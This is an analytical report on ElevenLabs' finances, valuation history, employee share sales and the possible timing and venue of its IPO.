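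Forbes's figure is therefore slightly higher than the ARR marks suggest. The difference is small enough to come from rounding, since Staniszewski usually says when ARR passed a mark, not by how much, or from sales that ElevenLabs does not count as recurring. The two sets of numbers support each other reasonably well, though Forbes may have got its figure from the company.

### The estimate of $116 million in profit

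Forbes also estimated that ElevenLabs made a net profit of $116 million over the same twelve months, a margin of 60%. Most AI firms lose money, so this would make ElevenLabs an exception. It is believable that the company was profitable, but harder to believe that it made that much.

A profit of $116 million on revenue of $193 million leaves $77 million for all costs. ElevenLabs grew from about 70 employees to 330 in the year to September 2025, so it had perhaps 200 on average. At $200,000 each in pay and payroll taxes, they would have cost $40 million. The remaining $37 million, 19% of revenue, had to cover the computers that train and run the models, payments to voice owners, language model fees, marketing and offices. That is tight but possible, since speech models can be much smaller than the largest language models, and Staniszewski says his research relies more on model design than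 on model size.

Taxes make a net profit of $116 million less plausible, because net profit normally means profit after tax. If ElevenLabs had paid Britain's main corporation tax rate of 25% on all its profit, it would have needed about $155 million before tax to keep $116 million. Its total costs would then have been only $38 million, or about $190,000 per employee. If staff cost what the estimate above assumes, that would have left nothing for computing. Earlier losses and tax relief for research could have reduced the bill. More probably, Forbes used "netted" loosely, to mean profit before tax or before some other large cost.

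One such cost may be the shares and options that technology companies give employees as part of their pay. Accounting rules require companies to deduct the value of these from profit, even though no cash leaves the company. ElevenLabs' employees have sold shares in three tender offers since September 2025, which suggests that shares are a substantial part of their pay. An estimate based on cash costs would leave this out, but a prospectus would include it. A margin of 60% would also be ordinary if it were a gross margin, which deducts the cost of running the service but not research, sales or administration.

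Costs have risen since then. ElevenLabs had 530 employees in May 2026 and 800 in September. Over the year to September, its staff grew about 2.4-fold and its ARR nearly tripled, so hiring alone need not have reduced the margin. Other costs are growing alongside the agents business. More than 1,000 contractors label audio data, according to The Next Web's report from Paris. Staniszewski said there that the company had paid more than $22 million to people who license their voices to it. Engineers also adapt the agents to large customers' businesses, which costs more than letting an author sign up on a website.

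The same report estimates that ElevenLabs pays "tens of millions of dollars a year" to the companies whose language models it uses. If the amount were $50 million, it would be about a tenth of revenue over the past year. ElevenLabs passes these fees on to customers without a markup, so they bring in no profit, and if it counts them as revenue, they lower its margin. Suppose it charges 8 cents for a minute of conversation and keeps 60% of that, or 4.8 cents. If it also counts 2 cents of language model fees as revenue, its revenue rises to 10 cents and its margin falls to 48%. More business from agents could therefore increase its profit while reducing its margin.

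ElevenLabs has published little that could replace Forbes's estimate. When it announced a new head of sales and a new finance chief in September 2026, it emphasised the growing share of enterprise revenue but did not mention profit, margins or the cost of computing. The 60% figure is now a year old and dates from when ElevenLabs had less than half as many employees and much less business from agents. ElevenLabs was probably making money in late 2025, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether it still is after more than doubling its staff.

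### What the British filings show

British companies must file annual accounts at Companies House, a public register, even if their shares are not publicly traded. ElevenLabs' British subsidiary, Eleven Labs Ltd, has been on the register since 4 January 2022 under the number 13826669. Beauhurst's *ElevenLabs*, a profile in a commercial database of British companies, lists turnover, operating profit, assets and cash of £0.00 for every year from June 2021 to June 2024 in its free version.

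These zeros are almost certainly placeholders for data that Beauhurst sells to subscribers. The company did not exist in June 2021, the profile also gives the number of employees as "£0.00", and the list of investments repeats one line, £1.5 million on 15 January 2024, eleven times. The profile is not evidence that the subsidiary earned nothing or filed accounts showing zeros.

Even the full filings of Eleven Labs Ltd would not show how profitable ElevenLabs is. A subsidiary's accounts cover only its own sales and costs, and customers in other countries may sign contracts with another company in the group. Groups also charge their subsidiaries for services and the use of technology, which moves profit from one company to another without changing the total. A British subsidiary that does research for the rest of the group could report a small, steady profit even if the group as a whole had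 large profits or losses. Smaller companies can also omit the profit and loss account from their public filings.

Group accounts would remove these internal payments and show what ElevenLabs earned from outsiders. ElevenLabs did not have to publish any for the September share sale. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs in talks for tender offer at $22bn valuation, doubling February mark* (2026) pointed out in July that a tender offer avoids the disclosure that comes with raising new money, and that Bloomberg's sources had not said what revenue the price was based on. The investors who bought the shares may well have seen accounts in private, but anyone else will probably have to wait for the prospectus.

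## How investors have valued the company before an IPO

Investors who bought ElevenLabs shares in September 2026 paid about twice what others had paid in February. The company's valuation had risen from $9 million to $22 billion in four years, and by November investors were discussing a valuation of $33 billion. Two of the deals were employee tender offers, which brought ElevenLabs no new money.

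### The deals so far

| Date | Valuation | Amount | Lead investors | New money for ElevenLabs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $9 million | $2 million | Not stated | Yes |
| June 2023 (Series A) | $100 million to $120 million | $19 million | Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andreessen Horowitz | Yes |
| January 2024 (Series B) | $1.1 billion | $80 million | The same three | Yes |
| January 2025 (Series C) | $3.3 billion | $180 million | Andreessen Horowitz, ICONIQ Growth | Yes |
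| September 2025 (staff sale) | $6.6 billion | $100 million | Sequoia, ICONIQ | No |
| February 2026 (Series D) | $11 billion | $500 million | Sequoia | Yes |
| September 2026 (staff sale) | $22 billion | $300 million | Wellington, T. Rowe Price | No |
| Early 2027 (in talks) | $33 billion | Not reported | Not reported | Probably |

The early valuations are the least certain. ElevenLabs (2026) reports a $9 million valuation for its first round, and Slator's *ElevenLabs Series B* reports that the company raised $2 million in that round. Latham & Watkins (2023), a law firm that advised two of the lead investors in the Series A, announced that round without a valuation. Fortune (2024) cites the database PitchBook for a Series A valuation of $100 million, but Forge's *ElevenLabs IPO*, a page based on the company's legal filings, lists $120 million. Fortune attributes a $1.1 billion valuation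 in the next round to an unnamed person, and Forge's figure of $1.09 billion supports it.

By January 2025 the company had raised $281 million in total, according to ElevenLabs (2025), and the Series D brought that to $781 million. More investors later joined the Series D at the same valuation. Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026) names BlackRock and Nvidia among them and reports that ElevenLabs had raised "more than $550 million". That figure is probably for the Series D alone, since the company's total was already higher.

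Since January 2024, every valuation has been a multiple of 11, after the company's name. ElevenLabs mentions this habit in its job advertisements, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund in talks to invest in ElevenLabs*. The 2022 valuation of $9 million also fits if it left out the $2 million raised, because the company was then worth $11 million after the investment. Choosing multiples of 11 makes the valuations less precise than they look, since an investor who thought ElevenLabs was worth $21 billion and one who thought it was worth $23 billion might both have agreed to $22 billion.

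### The price of a dollar of recurring revenue

Dividing each valuation by annual recurring revenue (ARR) shows how much of the rise came from ARR growth and how much from investors paying more per dollar of ARR.

| Deal | Valuation | ARR at about that time | Valuation divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $3.3 billion | About $120 million (estimate) | About 28 |
| September 2025 | $6.6 billion | Over $200 million | 33 |
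| February 2026 | $11 billion | Over $330 million | 33 |
| September 2026 | $22 billion | $600 million | 37 |
| Talks in November 2026 | $33 billion | $700 million | 47 |

The valuation doubled between February and September 2026. ARR rose by about 80% and the ARR multiple by only 10%, so most of the increase came from growth. From September to the November talks, ARR rose by 17% and the multiple by 29%. Investors would be paying more for each dollar of ARR even though percentage growth had slowed since the spring. A valuation of $33 billion would be 62 to 65 times the estimated revenue of $505 million to $530 million for the past twelve months.

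But the multiple of 47 compares a price for 2027 with the ARR of November 2026. If ARR keeps rising by $29 million a month, its average since April, it will be about $815 million at the end of March, and the multiple would be about 40, not far above September's. The February multiple also uses an earlier ARR. The $330 million dates from the end of December, and ARR had probably passed $360 million when ElevenLabs announced the deal, which would make the multiple about 30.

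High multiples can also turn out to be cheap. When investors valued ElevenLabs at $1.1 billion in January 2024, Slator warned that "a lot of things have to go right" for it to grow into that valuation. Two years later, its annual recurring revenue was almost a third of that valuation.

### Synthesia, Mistral and Cohere

Stanciuc calls the $33 billion price steep next to two other European AI companies. One is Synthesia, a London AI video company that investors valued at $4 billion in January 2026, about 29 times its yearly revenue of roughly $140 million. The fair comparison is with ElevenLabs' multiple of 33 in February, not the 47 under discussion in November. Stasiuk describes the $140 million as ARR. If it was actual revenue for a year, Synthesia's ARR was probably higher and its multiple lower, which would widen the gap with ElevenLabs.

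The other company, Mistral, is a French developer of language models. Its €21 billion valuation dates from September, but its $400 million revenue figure dates from early in the year. At $1.10 to $1.20 per euro, the valuation is $23 billion to $25 billion, or 58 to 63 times that revenue. ElevenLabs' September valuation was 63 to 67 times its ARR at the start of the year, so investors valued the two companies much alike by this measure. To match ElevenLabs' September multiple of 37, which uses more recent revenue, Mistral would have needed annualized revenue of roughly $630 million to $690 million by then.

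The third comparison is Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose valuation and revenue figures are only a month apart. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere to Offer Secondary Sale of Employee Shares* (2025) gives a valuation of $7 billion and annualized revenue of $150 million, so Cohere was valued at 47 times revenue. ElevenLabs was valued at 33 times revenue in the same autumn. A $33 billion valuation would therefore be expensive by ElevenLabs' own standards but not unheard of among AI companies. All three comparisons are with private companies, though, and if investors are overpaying for AI in general, they may have overpaid for these too.

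### How a staff sale works

ElevenLabs has not published the terms of its tender offers, but such sales usually follow the same steps. A company agrees a price with one or two lead investors, who may inspect its accounts, and other investors sign up for part of the purchase. The company then decides who may sell and how much. In 2025 ElevenLabs let staff who had worked there for more than a year take part, according to Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs confirms employee share sale at $6.6BN valuation* (2025). Eligible staff receive the terms in writing and have a fixed period to decide, at least 20 business days under American rules. If they offer more shares than the investors want, the company usually reduces each person's sale by the same proportion. The investors then pay for the shares and receive them, and the sellers get the money after deductions such as tax.

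Many employees have share options, which let them buy shares at a price fixed when the company granted the options. Suppose an engineer has options on 10,000 shares at $6 each and may sell a fifth of them. Forge gives a price of $54.18 for the main Series D shares, so a doubled valuation implies about $108 a share. The engineer would sell 2,000 shares for $216,000, pay $12,000 of that to buy them under the options, and keep $204,000 before tax. The value of the other 8,000 options would still depend on the company's future.

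Without such sales, employees can own valuable shares and still lack the cash to buy a flat, which gives them reason to press for an IPO or leave for a company whose shares they can sell. Staniszewski had seen this at Palantir, where employees could not easily sell their shares for nearly 15 years, according to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him, *ElevenLabs hits $200M ARR and launches $100M tender offer at $6.6B valuation* (2025). When ElevenLabs announced the 2025 sale, it promised "continuous liquidity opportunities", meaning regular chances to sell.

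Employees could make substantial sums from the 2025 share sale without an IPO. ElevenLabs had about 70 employees a year before the sale, and if they alone had sold the full $100 million of shares, they would have received an average of $1.4 million each. The company did not need an IPO to raise cash either. According to the same summary, Staniszewski said in 2025 that ElevenLabs didn't need the capital, and it raised another $500 million five months later.

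*‘Let our people share in some of the value’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the European technology publication Sifted the 2026 sale would help the company hire and keep researchers. He also said that he still wanted ElevenLabs to be ready for a possible listing in two to two and a half years, between September 2028 and March 2029. That leaves little time if preparations start only in 2028.

### Why early investors may still want an IPO

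ElevenLabs calls the September 2026 deal an employee tender offer, but Dina and Tech.eu's *ElevenLab’s valuation doubles to $22BN, as completes $300M employee tender offer* (2026) both report that existing investors also sold shares. The two articles appeared within minutes of each other and may rest on the same briefing, and neither gives the amount investors sold. If they are right, some early backers have begun to take their money out without an IPO.

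Shareholders cannot all cash out through sales like September's. Forge's figures show that the Series A investors received about 31 million shares for their $19 million. At the price implied by the September deal, those shares would be worth more than $3 billion. Buying them all would take about eleven sales of that size, even if all the money went to the Series A investors and none to later investors or staff.

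Venture capital funds typically have to return money to their own investors after about ten years. For those that invested in 2022 and 2023, that deadline falls in the early 2030s, so a listing in 2029 would be soon enough. They could also sell through a takeover or to another private investor, but few buyers can afford a company valued at $22 billion. Staff sales relieve the pressure for an IPO in the next year or two, but for the largest early shareholders they mostly postpone that pressure.

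### What an ordinary share is worth

The preferred shares that venture investors buy in a funding round are usually worth more than the ordinary shares that employees normally hold, because preferred shares come with protections that ordinary shares lack. A headline valuation is calculated as if every share were worth as much as the ones investors have just bought. The finance scholars Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev have argued that this makes headline valuations of private companies too high.

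According to Forge, if someone buys ElevenLabs or it closes down, each preferred shareholder can either take back their original investment or convert to ordinary shares and take a proportional part of the proceeds. No round of investors gets paid before another.

Suppose another company bought ElevenLabs for $5 billion, less than half its Series D valuation. The Series D investors own about 9.3 million of roughly 203 million shares, so splitting the price evenly across all shares would give them $230 million. They would instead take back their $500 million. The earlier investors paid so little for their shares that they would get more by converting them to common stock. They and the staff would split the remaining $4.5 billion, or about $23 a share, while the main Series D shares would bring in $54.18 each. The February valuation was calculated as if both kinds of share were worth the same.

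The loss to the staff would be smaller than this gap suggests. If all shares had been equal, each would have received $24.60, so the protection would reduce the other shareholders' payout by about 6%. In an IPO, preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones, which removes the difference. ElevenLabs has also raised little relative to its value. The $781 million that investors have the right to take back is 7% of an $11 billion valuation and less than 4% of a $22 billion one. The terms Forge lists are also milder than those at some companies, which promise new investors payment ahead of everyone else or extra shares if an IPO goes badly. Preferred shares therefore probably inflate ElevenLabs' headline valuation only slightly.

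Investors in the Series D also paid different prices. Forge shows that they bought about $33 million of the shares at three prices between $42.14 and $48.76, below the main price of $54.18, but gives no reason. Two of the lower prices are exactly 10% and 20% below the main one. Discounts like these are common for investors who provide money before a round and receive their shares when it closes. The $11 billion valuation uses the $54.18 price. At $42.14, the company would have been worth about $8.6 billion.

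The argument about preferred shares applies less to a staff sale. If the buyers received the employees' ordinary shares, they paid about $108 each for shares without protection, and the $22 billion valuation would not be inflated in this way. But companies sometimes convert the shares to preferred ones as part of the sale, and any existing investors who sold probably already held preferred shares. ElevenLabs does not say which kind the buyers received.

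A staff sale is an imperfect guide to value. Only about 1.4% of the company changed hands in September, and investors may pay extra for a small stake if it helps them get into the next round. The $6.6 billion valuation of 2025 deserves more caution, because existing investors led that sale. They paid $100 million at double the previous valuation, which also doubled the paper value of the shares they already owned. This gave them less reason than an outsider to bargain hard, although they still had $100 million at stake.

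### Wellington and T. Rowe Price

The September 2026 buyers were a more independent group. Six of them, including Goldman Sachs and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, had never invested in ElevenLabs before. But Sacra reports that Wellington, one of the two lead investors, had joined the Series D by May.

Wellington and T. Rowe Price are large fund managers that invest mostly in listed shares but also buy into private companies, often in the years before an IPO. ElevenLabs welcomed them as "long-term institutional investors with the experience our next stage of growth requires", which sounds like a reference to a listing. Their involvement could make an IPO easier because they can keep their shares afterwards and buy more, whereas a venture fund eventually has to sell. A company preparing to list also benefits from a few shareholders who know it well and whose judgement other fund managers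 respect.

The $300 million share purchase does not show when ElevenLabs will list. Fund managers like these can hold private shares for years, and Staniszewski was talking about an IPO long before they invested. The purchase also does not prove that $22 billion was the right price, because it was split among more than a dozen investors, and firms of this size can absorb a loss on such a small investment. T. Rowe Price's praise for the company in the announcement is not independent evidence either, since it was buying the shares.

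American mutual funds regularly publish their holdings and must estimate the value of any that are not publicly traded. If either manager put ElevenLabs shares into such a fund, the fund's filings could show outsiders how the manager values the company between deals.

### The talks at $33 billion

Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's 25 November report, writes that ElevenLabs plans to start the funding round at a $33 billion valuation in the first quarter of 2027, although some investors want it to start sooner. Bloomberg's unnamed sources may gain from a higher price, and the reports don't include the amount to be raised.

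Events only partly matched Bloomberg's two earlier reports on ElevenLabs' 2026 deals. In July, its sources described a sale of staff shares that would value the company at roughly $22 billion, and ElevenLabs completed one at that valuation. In September, its sources described a funding round of more than $500 million, with the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund in talks to invest. Two weeks later, ElevenLabs announced only the $300 million staff sale. The buyers included EQT, the Swedish firm that manages the fund, but ElevenLabs did not say whether EQT had used the fund's money. The company may have postponed the larger round until 2027, in which case the November report describes the same plan at a higher valuation.

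A higher private valuation would make it harder for ElevenLabs to list. Investors who buy at $33 billion will not want an IPO at less, and staff who join at that price could find their options worthless. As an illustration, if public investors would pay 24 times ARR, about half the multiple that $33 billion represents on November's figures, ElevenLabs would need ARR of about $920 million to list at $22 billion and $1.4 billion to list at $33 billion. If it kept adding $29 million a month, it would reach those levels around July 2027 and November 2028.

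## What preparing for an IPO involves, and where the shares could be listed

An IPO takes about six months on average, from when a company brings its advisers together to the first day of trading, according to the *IPO Handbook* from GPW, the company that runs the Warsaw Stock Exchange. The estimate assumes that the company already has the right legal form, and it leaves little time to fix years of accounts. ElevenLabs has begun that slower groundwork but, as far as is publicly known, has not started the six-month process.

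### Accounts for 2026 may already count

A prospectus must contain audited accounts for three past years, according to GPW, which adds that EU rules were due to reduce this to two in June 2026. The accounts must cover the whole group. The latest audited year can be no more than 16 months old, or 18 if the company also supplies audited half-year accounts.

If ElevenLabs uses calendar years, as its British subsidiary does, a listing in late 2028 would need accounts for 2026 and 2027 under the two-year rule. The prospectus would therefore rely on the company's bookkeeping from 2026, even if Staniszewski only starts preparing in 2028. Auditors can audit old records, but this is slow and expensive if the company didn't keep them with an audit in mind.

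American rules normally require a company going public to provide three years of audited results. A company with annual revenue below $1.235 billion can provide two, and is exempt from some audit requirements for up to five years after listing. If ElevenLabs's ARR keeps rising by $29 million a month, its revenue would be about $900 million in 2027 and $1.25 billion in 2028, just above the limit. It would qualify if it filed in 2028, but might not if it waited for its 2028 results. The limit dates from 2022 and is due for an inflation adjustment in 2027, which may let the company earn slightly more and still qualify.

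ElevenLabs sells prepaid credits, which complicates its accounting. Under its October 2026 terms of service, credits normally expire after twelve months and the company does not usually refund them (ElevenLabs, 2026). If a customer buys $1,200 of credits on 1 December and uses $100 of them by the end of the year, ElevenLabs has received $1,200 in cash but has earned only about $100. It owes the customer the rest in speech it has yet to generate. If customers reliably let a tenth of their credits expire, the company can count slightly more than $100 as earned, but it needs good records of past use to show this to an auditor.

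Internal financial controls are the routine checks that make such numbers trustworthy. One control might compare the number of characters a customer generated with the number billed, and another might prevent one employee from both changing a price and approving a refund. After an American IPO, managers must report on these controls every year, starting with the company's second annual report. Auditors also test the controls at larger companies. ElevenLabs announced in October that it had renewed its certifications for security, privacy and responsible AI, but these do not cover whether a company records its revenue correctly.

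This work now falls to Ethan Tandowsky, who became chief financial officer in September 2026. He came from Adyen, a Dutch payments company that listed in Amsterdam in 2018. According to ElevenLabs, he joined Adyen's finance team in 2016, "helped take the company public" two years later and became its finance chief in 2023. Dina therefore overstates his part by describing him as the finance chief who took Adyen public.

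Tandowsky's later experience at Adyen may be more useful to ElevenLabs. Adyen grew from 400 to 5,000 employees while he was there, and its revenue rose twentyfold. It earns small fees on a very large number of payments, so its finance team had to track small amounts reliably, much as ElevenLabs' must. He knows European accounting standards and investors well, but Adyen has no American listing, so for an IPO in New York he would probably want colleagues who have worked under American rules on internal controls.

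### The parent company is almost certainly American

Journalists place ElevenLabs' headquarters in different cities. Notes from Poland (2026), an English-language news site, puts them in New York, while the company's blog referred to its "London HQ" in June. Both are defensible because a company can call any of its main offices its headquarters. The legal seat, where the parent company is incorporated, is separate from the headquarters. It determines which company law governs the shares and affects which listing rules apply.

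Several documents suggest that ElevenLabs is registered in Delaware, the American state where most venture-backed companies incorporate. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over voice data, names the defendant as "Eleven Labs Inc., a Delaware corporation". ElevenLabs used the same name in *Defendant Eleven Labs Inc.’s Opening Brief* (2024), when it asked a federal court in Delaware to move another case to New York. Customers outside Europe contract with Eleven Labs Inc., at an address on Madison Avenue and under New York law. The July 2024 terms for Europe (ElevenLabs, 2024) show that British and EU customers then signed with the same company.

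These documents do not prove that Eleven Labs Inc. is the parent, because an American subsidiary could also sign contracts and be sued. Endole's *Eleven Labs Ltd*, a profile based on public filings, removes most of the remaining doubt by showing that the British company has one shareholder. ElevenLabs has sold shares to dozens of investors, so they can't have invested in Eleven Labs Ltd.

It is also far too small, with total assets of £1.31 million and 22 employees at the end of 2024, when the group had already raised $101 million. Companies House's *Company Overview for ELEVEN LABS LTD (13826669)* lists it as a private limited company, which cannot offer shares to the public without first converting.

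The parent is therefore almost certainly Eleven Labs Inc., unless a holding company that these documents don't mention sits above it. One could still fairly say that ElevenLabs is run from London. Staniszewski lives in England, according to Endole, and much of the engineering team is in Poland.

ElevenLabs could make a new British or Dutch company the group's parent before listing, with shareholders swapping their shares in the Delaware company for shares in the new one. This needs shareholders' consent and can create tax bills. American tax law may also still treat the new parent as an American company if the same people own nearly all of it. Staying in Delaware is simpler, so ElevenLabs would need a strong reason to move.

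### Directors and the founders' votes

A public company needs directors who can challenge its managers. Under GPW's code of good practice, at least two members of the supervisory board should be independent, and the finance chief should sit on the management board. A company may depart from the code if it explains why, though investors may then pay less for the shares. The New York exchanges are stricter and normally require a majority of independent directors and an audit committee of at least three members. Companies have up to a year after the IPO to meet both requirements.

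The only known outside director is Andrew Reed, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who was to join the board as part of the February funding round, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026). Reed represents an existing shareholder whose interests may differ from those of later investors. Under American rules he could still count as independent of management, but the test for the audit committee is stricter, and a director tied to a large shareholder may fail it. ElevenLabs is not known to have an audit committee, and it would probably need two or three more outside directors, including one with experience of company accounts. Finding them can take months, so it would be sensible to start before 2028.

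The founders must also decide how many votes to keep. GPW explains that founders' shares can carry at most two votes each, a limit set by Polish company law, and that a company cannot issue more such shares once it has listed. Delaware law has no such limit, and many American technology founders hold shares with ten votes each. If the two founders owned 20% of the company when it listed, they would have a third of all votes with two votes per share and 71% with ten.

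British filings suggest that ElevenLabs' founders, Staniszewski and Dąbkowski, together still held most of the company's votes in late 2025. Endole lists both as people with significant control over Eleven Labs Ltd, although that company has only one shareholder. British rules treat the people who control a foreign parent as also controlling its British subsidiary, which would explain the entry. The entry could instead date from the company's early days and never have been corrected.

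### From choosing the banks to the first trade

The formal work usually begins with choosing an investment bank as global coordinator. GPW advises companies to ask several banks for proposals and to look at their past deals, their analysts and their reach among investors. The coordinator sets the timetable and makes a first estimate of the company's value, and other banks join to help sell the shares. Goldman Sachs, which runs IPOs, bought a small stake in ElevenLabs in September and may hope to be coordinator, but the stake does not show that it has been chosen.

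Lawyers and bankers then inspect the company for problems and write the prospectus with its managers. The company must also decide how many new shares to issue and how many existing shares its shareholders will sell. Adyen's 2018 IPO included only existing shares. ElevenLabs might do much the same if it still has plenty of cash, because its early investors would have more reason to sell shares than the company would have to raise money.

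The regulator reads the draft and sends back questions. Poland's Financial Supervision Authority (KNF) takes about two and a half to three months from first submission to approval. In the United States, a company can submit its draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confidentially. The SEC usually replies in about a month, and several rounds may follow. It might ask ElevenLabs how it calculates ARR, or whether it counts the fees it passes on to language model companies as revenue, and why. The company must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts the main marketing to investors, so outsiders might first see ElevenLabs' full accounts only a few weeks before they can buy the shares.

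Marketing starts before the prospectus is public. In what GPW calls an "early look", managers meet a few large investors, perhaps a dozen at most, to gauge their reactions. Those who seem likely to place large orders get a second, more detailed meeting. Wellington and T. Rowe Price would be obvious candidates because they already own ElevenLabs shares. Analysts at the banks spend about four weeks writing reports on the company and then discuss them with dozens of investors. Finally, the managers go on a roadshow, five to ten days of meetings with the most important funds.

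During the roadshow, the banks build an order book, which records how many shares each fund would buy and at what price. Suppose ElevenLabs offers 10 million shares, about 5% of the company, and funds would buy a total of 4 million at $120, 7 million at $110, 10 million at $105 or 15 million at $100. The highest price at which all the shares sell is $105, which would raise $1.05 billion and value the company at a little over $21 billion. In practice, the banks might choose $100. GPW lists a price that leaves room for the shares to rise as one ingredient of a successful IPO, though whoever sells at that price receives less money for their shares.

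Existing shareholders usually promise not to sell for a time after the IPO, which is known as a lock-up. GPW gives the usual period as 180 or 360 days. Without a lock-up, staff and early investors could all sell in the first week and push the price down. If ElevenLabs listed in May 2029, a 180-day lock-up would stop its employees from selling until November, and a 360-day one until the following May. Earlier share sales by staff would make that wait easier.

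### What executives may say in the meantime

When a company is preparing an offering, its lawyers draw up rules on what managers may say in public. GPW writes that these rules apply throughout the preparations and the offering, and for some time after the first day of trading. They are meant to ensure that investors rely on the prospectus, for which the company is legally responsible, rather than on enthusiastic interviews.

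American law defines an offer of shares broadly. Before the company files publicly, it may discuss a possible IPO with large professional investors but may not promote it to anyone else. It can keep advertising its products and publishing its usual kind of factual news. After the filing, written publicity about the offering has to closely follow the prospectus. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google had to add the text to its prospectus.

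Staniszewski can say "We'd love to IPO" on a conference stage because no offering exists yet. The same remark a few weeks before a filing could lead the SEC to delay the sale. He could still talk then about how people will speak to machines, as Dina reports he did in London, but a lawyer would have to approve any new ARR milestone or growth forecast, which would also have to match the prospectus. If he suddenly stops answering questions about an IPO, that may be better evidence of an approaching filing than his naming another target year.

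### When ElevenLabs could list

GPW breaks its timetable into four stages, some of which overlap in practice.

| Stage | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Inspecting the company and writing the prospectus | About 3 months |
| Regulator's review | 2 to 3 months |
| Analysts' meetings with investors | About 2 weeks |
| Roadshow, pricing and first trade | About 2 weeks |
| **Total** | **6 to 7 months** |

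The estimate comes from an exchange that wants companies to list and deals mostly with companies much smaller than ElevenLabs. Advisers on American IPOs more often recommend one to two years of preparation, because they include work on accounts, controls and the board. The listing date depends on which kind of preparation Staniszewski means to start in 2028.

| Start of preparations | Listing after 7 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
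|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | August 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| July 2028 | February 2029 | July 2029 | July 2030 |
| December 2028 | July 2029 | December 2029 | December 2030 |

In theory, ElevenLabs could list as early as August 2028. Few companies list in August, when fund managers take holidays, so September is a more realistic earliest date. Even a September listing would require ElevenLabs to start preparing in the first weeks of 2028, get quick approval of its 2027 accounts and have no trouble with regulators.

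Two years of preparation from 2028 seems too pessimistic an estimate, because ElevenLabs has already done some of the work. Besides Tandowsky, it hired Ashley Kramer from OpenAI in September as its first chief revenue officer, and Beauhurst lists Farah Zaman as general counsel. These appointments don't prove that an IPO is planned, since a company with 800 employees needs such people anyway. ElevenLabs describes Tandowsky's job as scaling its "financial infrastructure", which would be useful even without a listing but is also how companies prepare their accounts and controls for one.

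So ElevenLabs is already preparing in the looser sense, but it probably hasn't begun GPW's readiness stage, which consists of inspecting the company, estimating its value, working out how to present it to investors and planning its communications. There is no public sign that it has hired banks or started any of this work for an IPO, so Staniszewski's remark in November makes most sense if he meant this formal stage.

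If the formal stage starts around the middle of 2028 and takes nine months to a year, ElevenLabs would list between April and July 2029, which seems the most likely period. That would give the company time to include its 2028 results and do the extra work of listing on two exchanges. It also fits his September aim of being ready by March 2029. A poor market could delay the listing by a year or more, even if the company is well prepared.

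### One share on two exchanges

In March, Staniszewski said ElevenLabs might list on two exchanges, including Warsaw, because he wanted to support innovation in his home region. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the other could be New York or London, dev.ua reports.

In a dual listing, the same kind of share trades on both exchanges. If the main listing were in New York, the American central depository would hold the shares, and its Polish counterpart, KDPW, would keep some of them in an account there through an intermediary. Investors in Warsaw would trade those shares in złoty. A broker could move shares between the markets when demand shifted, which would change the number in Warsaw but not the company's total.

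Traders keep the two prices close together. Suppose a share costs $108 in New York and a dollar buys 3.60 złoty, so the matching price in Warsaw is about 389 złoty. If the Warsaw price fell to 380, a trader could buy there for about $105.56 and sell in New York for $2.44 more. Enough of these trades would shrink the gap to roughly the cost of making them. These trades are easiest when both markets are open. Warsaw and New York normally overlap for about an hour and a half a day, while Warsaw and London are open together for nearly all of Warsaw's trading day.

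When a company lists on two exchanges, trading tends to gather on one of them. Buyers go where they expect to find sellers, so the busier exchange attracts more trading and the other can be left with too little for large orders. When the Italian bank UniCredit added a Warsaw listing in 2007, nearly all the trading stayed in Milan. ElevenLabs would have more Polish support than an Italian bank, and Polish savers might prefer to buy in złoty through their usual broker, but most large funds would probably still trade in New York or London.

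ElevenLabs would also have to satisfy two regulators, because a prospectus approved in Poland is valid elsewhere in the EU but not in Britain or the United States. The company would have to publish important news in both markets at the same time, and questions from either regulator could delay the whole offering.

### New York, London and Warsaw compared

| | New York | London | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
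| Reviewer of the prospectus | SEC | Financial Conduct Authority | KNF |
| Regular results | Usually quarterly | Half-yearly | Quarterly |
| Investors | Largest group of technology specialists | International funds, fewer technology specialists | Polish funds, foreign funds and many individuals |
| Main index | S&P 500 | FTSE 100 | WIG20 |
| Tax on buying shares | None | 0.5% on British companies, with a three-year exemption after a new listing | None on exchange trades |

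New York's strongest attraction is its investors. Most of ElevenLabs' large backers are American, and American funds and analysts follow more software and AI companies than their counterparts in London or Warsaw do. In New York, investors could compare ElevenLabs with its peers more easily, and large shareholders could sell without moving the price as much. But the company would also face heavier rules on internal controls and a greater risk of shareholder lawsuits if the price fell.

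ElevenLabs' Delaware parent company strengthens the case for listing in New York. Foreign companies can list there under lighter reporting rules, but a Delaware corporation cannot use them, even if its managers work in London. Nor could it easily escape American rules by listing in Europe, because American securities law restricts how Delaware companies sell shares abroad, and a company with enough shareholders may have to report to the SEC wherever it lists. If ElevenLabs listed in Europe, it could end up following American rules without the full benefit of the American market.

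ElevenLabs could still list in Europe. Silvair, a small software company incorporated in Delaware, listed on Warsaw's main market in 2018. EU rules also accept American accounting standards from companies outside the EU, so ElevenLabs might not have to restate its accounts under the international standards that the Warsaw exchange requires of groups. But it would have to explain to European investors why its shares carry American legal restrictions.

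Index membership matters because funds that copy an index must buy its members' shares. The S&P 500 requires a record of profits under American accounting rules, so ElevenLabs' profits before the cost of staff shares might not be enough. Newly listed companies also usually have to wait before joining. ElevenLabs would be large enough for the FTSE 100, but the index's nationality rules could exclude a Delaware company with a second listing in New York. Membership of the WIG20, Warsaw's main index, depends on the value of the shares available to the public and how much they trade, so a Warsaw listing with little trading might attract fewer Polish index funds than the company's size would suggest.

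The UK's tax on share purchases has been a weaker objection to listing in London since the government introduced the three-year exemption in November 2025. Shares in foreign companies are often outside the tax anyway. For a large fund, the gap between buying and selling prices can cost more than the tax, and that gap is usually smallest where the most shares trade, which for ElevenLabs would probably be New York.

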